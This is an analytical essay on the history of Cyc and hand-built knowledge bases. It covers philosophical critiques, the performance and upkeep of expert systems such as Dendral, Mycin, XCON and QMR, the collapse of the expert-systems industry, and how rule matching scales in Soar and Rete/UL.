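In discussing metaphor, Lenat and Feigenbaum took that day's lead story in the *Wall Street Journal*, about a court ruling against Texaco, and found metaphors throughout its first two sentences, including "battle", "dismantled", "crippling" and "brink". They concluded that understanding ordinary text takes even more knowledge than people usually suppose. They also held that such metaphors eventually rest on bodily experiences such as up, down, pain and cold. If they were right, they needed to explain how a program without a body could understand the words for those experiences. McCarthy doubted that metaphor was the main problem, since it is often hard to tell a metaphor from a technical term made from an old word.

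The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised a broader form of this problem in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", published alongside the longer version of their paper in 1991. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) quotes it at length in a survey of Cyc's critics. Smith held that the meaning of a structure in a program is inseparable from the inferences, conversations and social purposes it serves, and that the significance of an action can go beyond anything its representations contain. On this view, a knowledge base leaves out part of what its statements mean because it stores them apart from the occasions on which people use them.

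Smith distinguished ambiguity from indexicality, which is dependence on the speaker's situation. The word "pen" is ambiguous, and a program can handle it by listing its meanings and choosing one. "It is raining here" is indexical. It makes a different claim at every time and place, so a longer list of meanings doesn't help, and the program needs some link to the speaker's situation. On Smith's view, adding entries doesn't provide that link, because the program still isn't taking part in the situations its entries describe. He suggested that Lenat's team keep the English articles they worked from and use Cyc's data structures to index them, which would make Cyc the world's largest hypertext system.

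Yudkowsky proposed a test with a similar purpose, which is to replace every English name in a program with a random symbol and see what the program can still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple sets of axioms, but that the rest of its knowledge was fake. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person spoke or heard with a random symbol would also destroy their ability to converse.

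The test is a weaker objection to Cyc than Yudkowsky suggested. If "oak" becomes G17 and "tree" becomes G4, the engine can still draw the same conclusions, but a human reader can no longer tell that G17 refers to oaks. A program that answers an engineer's questions can rely on the engineer to connect its symbols to real things, while one that is supposed to read and learn without help has to make those connections itself. The objection is therefore much stronger against the later stages of Lenat's plan than against Cyc as a tool.

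Cyc's contexts partly addressed Smith's objection by letting the same statement be true under one set of assumptions and false under another. Provo reports that Hamid Ekbia, who attended a Cyc training course in 2002, welcomed them but thought they left the most serious problem unsolved: deciding which context an assertion belongs in. The builders could write rules for that too, but the sociologist Harry Collins argued that explaining how people interpret rules by appealing to further unstated rules leads to an endlessly branching set.

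Alison Adam, another critic Provo discusses, asked whose common sense Cyc contained. One of Cyc's examples was that a driver in late twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Adam worried that such simple examples hide differences of race, gender and age. She also observed that the builders might create separate contexts for capitalism and Marxism but not for feminist economics, which counts women's unpaid work. Adding entries could repair such omissions, but people would have to write them, and the builders would still choose which views to include.

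### Skill and the first-step fallacy

Unlike Lenat, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought common sense consists mostly of skills for dealing with things and people, which we acquire through practice. He and his brother Stuart wrote, in a passage Provo quotes, that people cannot retrieve this know-how as facts and rules. If common sense is skill rather than a set of statements, no collection of statements contains it, however large.

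Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus gave the example of a child who plays with liquids and solids for several years. The child may simply build up a stock of typical cases and responses to them. There may be no theory of everyday physics simpler than a list of all those cases, and the list is useless without the ability to recognize that a new case resembles an old one.

In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) didn't see how the Dreyfus brothers' "typical" case differs from the generality that a theory needs, and objected that they had not described the ability to recognize similarity. He argued that people can observe very little of what their own brains do, so recognition that feels immediate may still involve steps. The common-sense problem was unsolved, he wrote, but researchers had formulated it only in the 1950s and had taken until the late 1970s to formalize reasoning that withdraws a conclusion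 when new information arrives. He allowed that a machine might need processes besides logical inference.

He also thought that the brothers' account left out what statements are good for. His example was the Sherlock Holmes story about a stolen horse. Holmes knew that the dog had stayed silent and that its master was the horse's trainer, and he had to put the two facts together to conclude that the trainer was the thief. If people learn each skill separately, as the brothers seemed to suggest, it is hard to see how they can combine information from different sources, or why they communicate mainly in declarative sentences.

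McCarthy's reply is convincing as a defense of AI in general, but it is less help to someone building a knowledge base by hand. If people can't observe how they recognize a spill or judge a patient's condition, they can't dictate the rules for it. Dreyfus made this more modest version of the argument in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998). He said that experts are rarely aware of how they do what they do, and that their expertise may amount to a huge number of special cases, so extracting rules never ends. He cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which after 35 years of work on its rules could challenge a good amateur but could not play as well as an expert.

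Dreyfus also warned against what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, the belief that early success shows the last step is within reach. He compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. In 2012, he applied the warning to Cyc, whose goals he said kept receding. The warning is a good reason not to predict success from a promising start, but it isn't evidence that Cyc was on the wrong path. It also doesn't fit Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument well. Their learning curve stays almost flat until the knowledge base is large, so they could not expect much early success in learning and had little to extrapolate from.

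### A list in place of a procedure

In 2007, a year before the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote *Artificial Addition*, a parable about people who can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums of numbers from zero to a hundred, which experts enter by hand. If someone types two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator reports an error. Some researchers in the parable believe that real addition will emerge once the calculators hold all the arithmetic that everyone knows. Others want machines that learn sums by observing apples or by reading them on the web.

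A calculator that looks up sums in a table needs 10,201 entries to cover every pair of numbers from zero to a hundred. Covering numbers up to a thousand takes about a million entries, and up to a million takes about a trillion. A child who knows the hundred sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length. Enlarging the table never gives the calculator that rule, so its builders would see coverage improve slowly and never reach a threshold. Yudkowsky argues that when builders have to enter answers one at a time, they are probably missing the procedure that generates those answers.

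He gave a real example from AI. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if you then learn of a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Researchers devised dozens of special logics to handle cases like this, until Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities explained all of these cases together. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a thousand, independently, and that either one always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a burglary is about 50 percent. When you learn of the earthquake, the chance falls to 0.1 percent, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. The same calculation covers any other cause of an alarm, without a separate exception for each.

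Lenat could reply that Cyc was never just a table. Its general rules generate statements that nobody entered, such as "no mouse is a moose", and Hanson thought the Cyc team would probably agree that generating knowledge is better than storing it. Many everyday facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, also can't be worked out from general principles. The parable fits some parts of common sense, such as predicting where spilled water will go, better than others, such as knowing what people eat for breakfast.

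Yudkowsky's argument also counts against an approach that has since worked. One of the proposals he ridiculed was to train neural networks to do arithmetic without their creators ever understanding how they did it. Large language models have since acquired a wide range of abilities in roughly that way. A machine may well need a general procedure, as he argued, but people don't always have to discover it first.

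### The 1993 reviews and the reply

In 1990, Lenat and Guha published a book about Cyc, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. The dblp bibliography for volume 61 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (1993) lists six reviews of the book, by Charles Elkan and Russell Greiner, Drew McDermott, Robert Neches, Douglas Skuce, John Sowa and Mark Tuttle, followed by a 26-page reply from Guha and Lenat.

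Elkan and Greiner (1993), in *Book Review*, examined the main decisions behind Cyc's representation language and asked how anyone might validate claims about its performance. Validation matters a great deal for the threshold prediction because, if the builders choose the questions, a good answer may show only that they entered the right facts beforehand, and they can blame a bad answer on the knowledge base still being too small.

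Guha and Lenat replied that Cyc was "an engineering effort, aimed at constructing an artifact", rather than an experiment designed solely to test a hypothesis. They were building a store of information for many programs to share. If Cyc had a central assumption, it was that content was the bottleneck, and that researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting what they called "empty AIR", short for architecture, implementation and representation.

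This is a reasonable defense of the project, since a shared store can be useful without learning for itself. But it supports the prediction less well, because programs could benefit from Cyc whether enlarging it brings steady returns, falling returns or a threshold.

The philosopher Jack Copeland thought the team had started mass entry too soon. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), he reviewed CYC's treatment of substance, causality, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem, which includes working out what an action leaves unchanged. He found the solutions disappointing. Lenat considered the foundations more or less complete and planned to spend only 20 percent of the remaining effort on them. If Copeland was right, the other 80 percent went into entries that might need rewriting, as McCarthy had feared.

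### Insufficient at any size, or too large to write by hand

Some of these objections imply that no quantity of assertions would be enough. If Smith is right about meaning, Dreyfus about skill or Yudkowsky about the missing procedure, then even a complete knowledge base would fail at much of what Lenat and Feigenbaum expected of it. Automatic reading wouldn't help, because it would only supply more statements of the same kind. The system would still fail on some questions even when its knowledge base held every relevant statement, and a system built on other principles could do better with no explicit statements at all.

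Other objections concern only how hard a threshold would be to reach. Minsky's point about growing exceptions, Dreyfus's about endless special cases and Hanson's remark about how little of common sense Cyc held are all compatible with a threshold that requires more statements than paid staff can enter. If such a threshold exists, most failures should come from missing statements. Adding a missing statement should fix the failure and some related ones, performance should be best where entry has been densest, and a cheap, accurate source of new statements should improve performance everywhere. McCarthy's letter suggests a different pattern, in which progress stops at certain kinds of knowledge and resumes after a redesign.

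An outsider with access to the system could test these predictions by collecting its failures and checking whether the statements it needed were in the knowledge base. If any were missing, the tester would add them and try related questions that nobody had prepared for. If they were all present, the tester would give the engine more time, since it might not have found them in time. Any failures that remained would be evidence that more entries wouldn't help.

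The outcome of the Cyc project as a whole is much harder to interpret. Guha and Lenat wrote in 1990 that if Cyc failed, it might show whether the symbolic approach was flawed, and how. Copeland pointed out that the project might instead fail because the task was too difficult, which would reveal little about whether its assumptions were true.

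## Expert systems in service

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best evidence came from expert systems. By 1987, companies and laboratories had built thousands of them, and a few had grown for years while people used or tested them. None came near a million frames, so they can't establish what happens at that size. But they do show the effect of adding rules over the first few hundred or few thousand, where Lenat and Feigenbaum expected returns to rise steeply and then level off.

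### Dendral and the 43 million structures

Dendral's builders gave it one kind of chemical knowledge after another. Lenat and Feigenbaum list the effect on a single problem, finding every possible structure for a molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N.

| Knowledge added | Structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 2.9-fold |
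| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11-fold |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2-fold |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 | 1.07 million-fold |

This is a strong case of knowledge replacing search, because the problem stayed the same and only the knowledge changed. The result is also a count, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a blind search would need about 43 million processors to get the same speedup.

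Dendral is weaker evidence that returns rise as knowledge accumulates. The last set of rules cut the list of structures a million-fold, while the three before it together cut it only 40-fold. But the last set might have cut it nearly as much if the builders had entered it first, leaving the others almost nothing to remove. That last set, the spectral rules, also let Dendral use measurements of the actual sample from mass spectrometry, which weighs the fragments of a broken molecule, and nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects what surrounds its atoms. Part of the fall from a million structures to one therefore came from new data about the molecule, which Dendral could not have interpreted without the rules.

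### Mycin against physicians

Mycin had about 500 rules, and its builders wanted to know whether that was enough to match a specialist. In the late 1970s, Victor Yu and his colleagues at Stanford chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten treatment plans for each. These were Mycin's plan, the treatment the patient had actually received, and plans from five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the plans without knowing where each one came from.

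Eight raters judged ten cases and found Mycin's plan acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings. The faculty members scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. Mycin led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty, so it was about level with the specialists. By Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition, it had passed the competence threshold. But the test measured Mycin at only one size, so it can't show how capability changes as the knowledge base grows.

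All ten cases were also well inside Mycin's field. McCarthy's cholera patient was just outside it, and would probably have died if the doctor had followed Mycin's advice. Mycin's builders answered that the user would supply the common sense. A doctor could be presumed to know, for example, that a dead patient doesn't need antibiotics. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it means Mycin's good results depended on general knowledge that only the physician had.

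Mycin's rules were also hard to reuse. People who hadn't written them found them difficult to modify, and the rules were unsuitable for teaching medicine. Teaching someone to choose antibiotics is closely related to choosing them and draws on the same facts, but the rules mostly left out the reasons for their conclusions, so a teaching program needed knowledge that Mycin didn't contain. Mycin never went into routine use in a hospital.

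### XCON's eight years of added rules

Digital Equipment let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed the program that succeeded, R1, which Digital called XCON. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) recounts R1's first two years stage by stage, and Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984) continues the story from inside Digital.

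McDermott's prototype took three months of one person's work and could configure simple orders. From its mistakes on harder ones, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. But the number of rules tripled over the next five months. Each time an expert found a mistake, discussing it also brought up several related rules. McDermott was surprised to find that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

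Digital then tested the program on its 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the output. XCON made 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders, or 76 percent, had none. All the mistakes were easy to fix, and most were in details that human configurers didn't bother to work out. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, accuracy had reached 95 to 98 percent by 1986, when XCON had processed 80,000 orders and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

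| Date | Rules | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Simple orders correct |
| September 1979 | 750 | 12 mistakes on 50 recent orders |
| Mid-1980 | 500, after a rewrite | A few more functions than before |
| December 1980 | 850 | Problem reports on about 40 percent of orders since May |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Covered every VAX-11 computer made in the United States |
| 1986–87 | 6,200 | 95 to 98 percent of orders correct |

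On these figures, XCON got about three-quarters of orders right with its first 750 rules, and the next 5,450 added about 20 percentage points. That fits the flat upper part of Lenat and Feigenbaum's curve. But the task kept changing as the rules were added, so the table doesn't show how performance on a fixed task varies with knowledge. Of the 350 rules that XCON gained in the second half of 1980, about 100 corrected gaps in what it already did. The other 250 gave it new functions, such as planning the layout of the customer's room.

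The problem reports on XCON from 1980 fell about evenly into five groups: wrong data about a component, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the order as typed, and an unfounded complaint. Only the first three were failures of XCON's knowledge, and they affected roughly 24 percent of orders. The failure rate had been about the same in the test a year earlier, even though Digital had been correcting the program all along. Orders had become more complex in the meantime, and McDermott concluded that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Managers who had expected it to get 90 percent right by then were disappointed.

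All-or-nothing scoring could also have caused a sharp rise in XCON's results. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, and one wrong step spoiled it. If errors are independent, a program that gets 99.9 percent of its steps right completes 37 percent of orders correctly. That share rises to 74 percent at 99.97 percent step accuracy and 97 percent at 99.997 percent. Expert systems probably owed some of their reputation for sudden competence to this effect.

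### What it cost to keep XCON current

In 1980, four months of work by McDermott's group cut XCON from 750 rules to 500 while slightly expanding its abilities. The group removed about 100 rules that only checked whether a step was finished, 50 that looked up data, and 150 that were redundant or that a more general rule could replace. McDermott thought this kind of clutter was unavoidable, because builders discover what a program needs only by watching it fail, so they add rules piecemeal and the result becomes hard to follow. He expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

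Digital set up a group of twelve to run the program. Five maintained the rules, three collected component data, three worked on getting information to and from users, and one managed the rest. Each rule-writer needed about three months to become proficient in the language, and the group needed about a year, with a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could run the program alone. Digital later put its recruits through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

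By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as Digital's products changed. Wright and colleagues (1993) give a similar range, 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge. Staff therefore had to revise more than 3,000 rules a year, more than the whole program had contained in 1984. XCON still worked well, but it was getting harder to change. Digital designed a new rule language and began rewriting the program in it.

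The simple formula for growth by hand entry left out this kind of decay. If staff write *h* rules a year and a fraction *d* of the existing ones goes out of date, a base of *K* rules grows by

*h* − *dK*

a year, and stops growing when *K* reaches *h*/*d*. With *d* at one-half, the base can never hold more than twice what the staff can write in a year, however long they work. Everyday knowledge should last much longer than a parts catalog, since water will go on flowing downhill, so a common-sense knowledge base would have a far higher ceiling. It would still have one wherever it covered prices, products, laws or people.

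XCON also provides evidence about how the effort of adding an entry changes as a knowledge base grows. Lenat and Feigenbaum had drawn the speed of hand entry as nearly constant. In 1980, McDermott reported that new functions had been added with almost no change to the old rules. Seven years later, the maintainers found each change harder than before, which suggests that entry slowed as the system grew. A better rule language might have made the speed steady again, but people would have had to design the language and convert the rules to it.

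XCON's large body of configuration knowledge did not let it take on related tasks either. Two members of Digital's group extended it from one VAX model to the next, reusing many of the rules because the machines were so similar. Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components and looser constraints, so extending XCON to it required entering a large amount of new knowledge. A separate program, XSEL, helped sales staff choose components. Carnegie Mellon built it, and Digital had to train new people to maintain it because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system.

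### Internist-1 and QMR

The medical program Internist-1 and its successor grew for about two decades. Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician, began the work at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, intending Internist-1 to cover all of internal medicine. For each disease, the program listed findings and gave each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often the disease produces it. The program added up the evidence for every disease that might explain a patient's findings and ranked those diseases.

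By 1982 Internist-1 had profiles of about 500 diseases. Randolph Miller, Pople and Myers tested it that year on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 confirmed diagnoses. Internist-1 made 25 of them, clinicians at the patients' hospital had made 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal had made 35. Its builders judged it not reliable enough for clinical use. Few of the shortcomings they listed concerned missing diseases. The program could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, could not handle a patient with problems in several areas, and sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause.

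The team turned it into Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, a program for personal computers that left more of the judgment to the physician. By 1994 it covered over 600 diseases. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner et al., 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 hard cases based on real patients, and the researchers entered each case into every program using that program's own vocabulary. No program was best on every measure. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 52 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the program, and QMR placed it in the top five in 35 percent. On average, the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable, but each also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had overlooked.

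A second test of QMR distinguishes missing knowledge from other causes of failure. At a teaching hospital in Calgary, two physicians who knew the program but had not helped build it entered what a specialist would have known about 154 patients at the time of referral. QMR listed the correct diagnosis in its top five in 62 cases for the first physician and 56 for the second. It had no profile of the patient's disease in 17 cases, so in 75 of the first physician's 92 failures the disease was already in the knowledge base. If QMR had included all the missing diseases and recognized them as often as the others, the first physician's score would have risen from 62 cases to about 70.

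If the knowledge base is just too small, as in objections like Minsky's or Hanson's, most failures should come from missing statements. Here about four-fifths did not come from a missing disease, although the profile of a listed disease could have been incomplete. For a 42-year-old woman with fever, nausea and abdominal pain, QMR produced more than 200 possible diagnoses and ranked the correct one, an abscess, 156th. Adding diseases would make such a list longer. Another patient, a man with complications of diabetes, had developed arthritis, fever and worsening confusion. QMR offered 85 diagnoses, none of them the blood infection he had, though a clinician would have recognized the signs of infection at once. Twelve years earlier, Internist-1 had also failed on a patient with several problems.

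The physician's information about the patient may have mattered more than the medical knowledge in the program. In another test, which used 27 published cases with all the final laboratory and examination results entered, QMR ranked the correct diagnosis in its top five 93 percent of the time. The two tests used different cases, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is much larger than the missing diseases could explain.

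Such programs improved physicians' diagnoses a little. Friedman and colleagues (1999) gave 216 faculty members, residents and final-year medical students nine cases each, first without help and then with either QMR or Iliad. Their lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5 percent of cases without help and 45.4 percent with it. Two decades of entering knowledge by hand had produced a useful reminder for doctors, but it helped only when they could tell which of its suggestions were sensible.

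### How many systems stayed in use

During the boom years, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that IBM had 50 systems running and expected the number to double each year. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. Both companies were adding separate programs rather than enlarging a single one, and a rule added to one program did not improve the others.

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) telephoned to trace the first wave of commercial expert systems, using a catalog compiled in 1987. By 1992, about a third were thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by their owners. The most important causes were that users never accepted the system, its developers left, the company couldn't manage the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Many of these systems were short-lived for reasons other than poor performance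 or failure to pay for themselves.

Gill classes these as managerial issues, and two of them clearly are. A new vice president's decision to cancel a working program is not evidence about knowledge bases. But the loss of a developer would be a minor problem if someone else could read and change the rules. Mycin's rules were hard to modify for anyone who hadn't written them, and a large computer manufacturer with close ties to AI laboratories needed a year to take over XCON. If a smaller firm's only rule-writer resigned, the program could easily have become unusable within a few product cycles. In such cases the organization failed at a task that the technology had made unusually hard, and the failure would have done much less harm if the program could have updated itself.

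In a survey for the British government's Alvey program of computing research, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the expert systems in operation as relatively simple in form and scope. They thought this might help correct executives' misconceptions about the technology, and they wanted companies to treat the simple systems as a step toward more significant ones. A later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that British organizations made very little use of expert systems and often limited them to routine roles.

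### The decline of the industry

Companies that specialized in expert-system technology did worse than makers of ordinary computers. The trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies*, reviewing the 1989 market, described three hard years for makers of Lisp machines (computers designed to run Lisp), for language vendors and for most sellers of development tools. But the big hardware companies that supplied users of expert systems were doing reasonably well, and IBM, Digital and Sun saw these systems as one of the more promising ways to sell more machines.

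Cheaper hardware partly explains why the workstation makers failed. Du Pont's head of AI told Time that even the most sophisticated systems now ran on personal computers. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins noted that most business applications in Britain used local shells for personal computers. A shell is an inference engine sold with an empty knowledge base. A customer who could buy a shell for a personal computer had little reason to buy a specialized workstation, so the workstation makers could have failed even if every expert system had succeeded.

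Inflated expectations also contributed to the decline of expert systems. Gill noted that analysts had predicted a $4 billion market and that the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the 1980s as a bubble that government money had helped to inflate. He argues that AI's first real collapse came when that bubble burst at the end of the decade, and that the often-mentioned "AI winter" of the 1970s never happened. By about 2000, Teknowledge, one of the best-known expert-system companies of the boom, had about 50 employees and revenue that barely kept up with inflation.

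The collapse is thus poor evidence about whether knowledge bases have thresholds, since investors were reacting to sales, mostly of hardware and tools. It may also have limited the evidence, because a commercial bust affects research funding too, as Ted Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research*. Few laboratories after 1990 would have found it easy to raise money for a rule base ten times the size of XCON's.

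### Unpublished failures and the missing threshold

Publications give too favorable a picture of expert systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use and describes many of them as having a profound impact, in some cases cutting a task from days to minutes. But companies had little reason to write up systems that their staff ignored. Even Gill's sample started from cataloged systems, so it omits projects abandoned during development. Historians have the same difficulty with the field as a whole, because AI insiders and developers wrote most of the accounts, as Garvey (2018) notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*.

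Companies sometimes hid successes as well. A former industry analyst recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* hearing a United Airlines speaker tell a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system built in-house was earning the airline more than $100 million a year. United then let no one discuss it in public for a long time. Meanwhile, Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a wine adviser with about 40 rules.

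This bias leaves little evidence for the first of Lenat and Feigenbaum's claims, that performance on one task rises sharply. Nobody seems to have scored a working system on the same test cases at each size. XCON's totals suggest falling returns after the first 750 rules, which is consistent with the theory. The steep part of the curve should lie below 750 rules, but the evidence there is a prototype that handled simple orders and a larger version that handled most orders, which would also fit a gradual rise.

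The second claim is that a program with enough knowledge would cope outside its task. Publication bias makes the lack of reported examples more informative here, because companies and researchers had every reason to announce a program that handled cases its builders had never considered. It would have been the most publishable result in the field. The systems described here all gained new abilities only when people entered the rules for them. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected this of narrow programs, which had almost no general knowledge to fall back on. The largest of these systems, XCON, had 6,200 rules, nearly all about the parts of one company's computers.

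## Whether reasoning slows as knowledge grows

XCON had 6,200 rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a knowledge base well over a hundred times that size, and they thought existing reasoning methods would be good enough to use it. But a program has more to search through in a larger base. If the search grows much faster than the knowledge, the program could run out of time even when the base contains everything needed to answer a question.

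### What an extra rule costs

A rule can slow a program down even if it never applies. Before each step, the program has to find the rules whose conditions match the current facts, and every new rule adds another set of conditions to check.

A rule that does apply can slow reasoning much more. Suppose a program is looking for a chain of ten inferences and three rules apply at every step. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible chains. If someone adds a fourth rule that also applies at every step, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, which makes the search almost 18 times as long. The new rule could still shorten the search by providing a shortcut, but the shortcut would have to save at least three steps, because with four options at each step there are 65,536 chains of eight steps and 16,384 of seven.

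Dendral's rules had the opposite effect because they eliminated options. Lenat and Feigenbaum's best examples of knowledge replacing search worked this way. But many everyday statements only add options. "Every oak is a tree" lets a program draw one more conclusion and rules out very little.

The connections that let knowledge combine can also slow reasoning. If a larger base doubles each assertion's connections, a program that follows chains of four connections from one starting point has 16 times as many chains to consider. The extra chains may answer new questions, but the program also has to search through them when it answers old ones.

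### Learned rules that made programs slower

Programs that write their own rules made this extra reasoning time convenient to measure. One was Prodigy, a problem solver from Carnegie Mellon. After working on a problem, it analyzed why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a rule to guide that choice next time. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that such a rule is useful only if it saves more time in total than the program spends checking whether it applies.

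Checking a rule can take more time than the rule saves. For example, a rule might save ten seconds whenever it applies, but apply only once in a thousand steps. If the program checks the rule at every step, and each check takes a fiftieth of a second, the checks take twenty seconds per thousand steps. Some of Prodigy's rules were like this, and the program could end up slower after learning than before. Researchers called this the utility problem.

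Prodigy estimated how much each rule helped and how much it slowed the program, then discarded some rules and simplified the conditions of others. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, had also made it selective about what it learned. These remedies were sensible for a problem solver, but they are a difficulty for anyone who expects a qualitative change once a program has enough knowledge. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, objected that a program that relies on discarding rules can never accumulate a vast number of them.

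A different version of the problem turned up in Soar, a program its builders hoped would become capable of general intelligence. When Soar solved a subproblem, it stored the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it wouldn't have to solve the subproblem again. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared Soar's performance on eight tasks before and after learning. These are five of them.

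| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6-fold | 25-fold | 4 times slower |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5-fold | 16-fold | 1.2 times slower |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5-fold | 6.6-fold | About the same |
| Farmer | 14 | 11-fold | 2.2-fold | 5 times faster |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 12-fold | 1.1-fold | 10 times faster |

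Learning always cut the number of actions, but on the magic square task, the five chunks it added slowed each action so much that the task took four times as long. The slowdown came from the time needed to match particular chunks. The number of chunks can't explain it, since the syllogism task added twice as many and ran ten times faster.

Suppose a chunk applies when a route of ten links leads from the current position to a goal, and each point on the map connects to four others. To check the chunk, Soar may have to try 4¹⁰ routes, or about a million. Soar used to spread this search over many actions, but now does it while matching the conditions of a single rule, with no way to use its knowledge to guide the matching. Matching a chunk is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast every time.

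Tambe and colleagues addressed this by restricting the language so that each property of an object can have only one value. "Connected to", for example, has to become "north neighbor", "east neighbor" and so on. Each condition can then match in only one way, and the computation needed to match a chunk grows in proportion to its number of conditions. However, each chunk describes only one particular route, so Soar needs more chunks to cover the same cases.

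Expensive chunks were uncommon, appearing in only these four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history (the fourth was a small chess-queens puzzle). The same fault can occur in hand-written rules, but a programmer who notices a slow rule can rewrite it, so in a hand-built base slow rules mainly add labor. They would become a more serious problem once the program began learning on its own, because nobody would be reviewing what it added.

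### Matching 100,000 rules

Even if each rule takes little computation, a large number of rules can take a lot together. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* treats this as a separate problem from the "expensive chunk", a single learned rule that takes a lot of computation by itself. Restricting the language doesn't solve the problem of many rules.

The standard way to match many rules was the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon for programs with a few hundred to somewhat over a thousand patterns. Rete stores which conditions of each rule already hold, so when a new fact arrives, it checks only what that fact could change. It also checks opening conditions shared by several rules once, rather than separately for each rule.

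The Rete algorithm saves a lot of work as long as each new fact affects only a few rules. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* tests this on large programs, including one that learned 113,938 rules, the most in any rule-based program at the time. As the total number of rules grew, a new fact affected more of them, so Rete kept slowing down.

Doorenbos found out why and fixed much of it. Suppose 100,000 medical rules each require a recent journey, a rash and a fever, with a different journey in each rule. When a patient develops a fever, Rete tries to extend the partial match for all 100,000 rules, although the patient has made only one of the journeys. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects a rule from incoming facts about fever until its earlier conditions hold. It can also disconnect a rule from facts about journeys and rashes while no patient has a fever. Doing both to the same rule at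 once would prevent it from ever applying again, so Doorenbos devised a way of switching between them and proved that it minimized the resulting wasted work.

Doorenbos tested how the number of rules affects matching time, using Soar programs that other people had written for a variety of tasks. Each program learned at least 100,000 rules. With ordinary Rete, matching time rose in proportion to the number of rules. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* reported that, with his new algorithm, five of the seven programs could learn over 100,000 rules with no significant increase in matching time. His thesis reported that the algorithm greatly reduced or eliminated the slowdown caused by learned rules, known as the utility problem, in every program he tested.

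The Rete/UL results are good evidence that a rule base need not slow down as it grows. The rule base was also large for 1995, about sixteen times the size of XCON. A common-sense base might suit the method well, because most of its rules are irrelevant to any one situation. But Rete/UL only speeds up finding the rules that apply. If too many apply, the program still has to choose among them, and the search can still grow from 59,049 chains to over a million. The method also does little to speed up a single rule that is slow to match, and Soar's rules were much simpler than the statements Lenat's team wanted to write.

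### Expressive language, complete reasoning and speed

How hard it is to reason with a statement depends on the logical language it's written in. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a technical overview from the company Lenat set up to develop Cyc, ranks logical languages from least expressive and most efficient to most expressive and least efficient. In the simplest, each statement is an indivisible token. Languages in the next group can express that Fido is a dog and that dogs are mammals. This group includes the knowledge graphs many companies use, which store facts as three-part statements. First-order logic adds nested uses of "every" and "there is". Higher-order logic also allows statements about other statements, such as what one government believes another wants.

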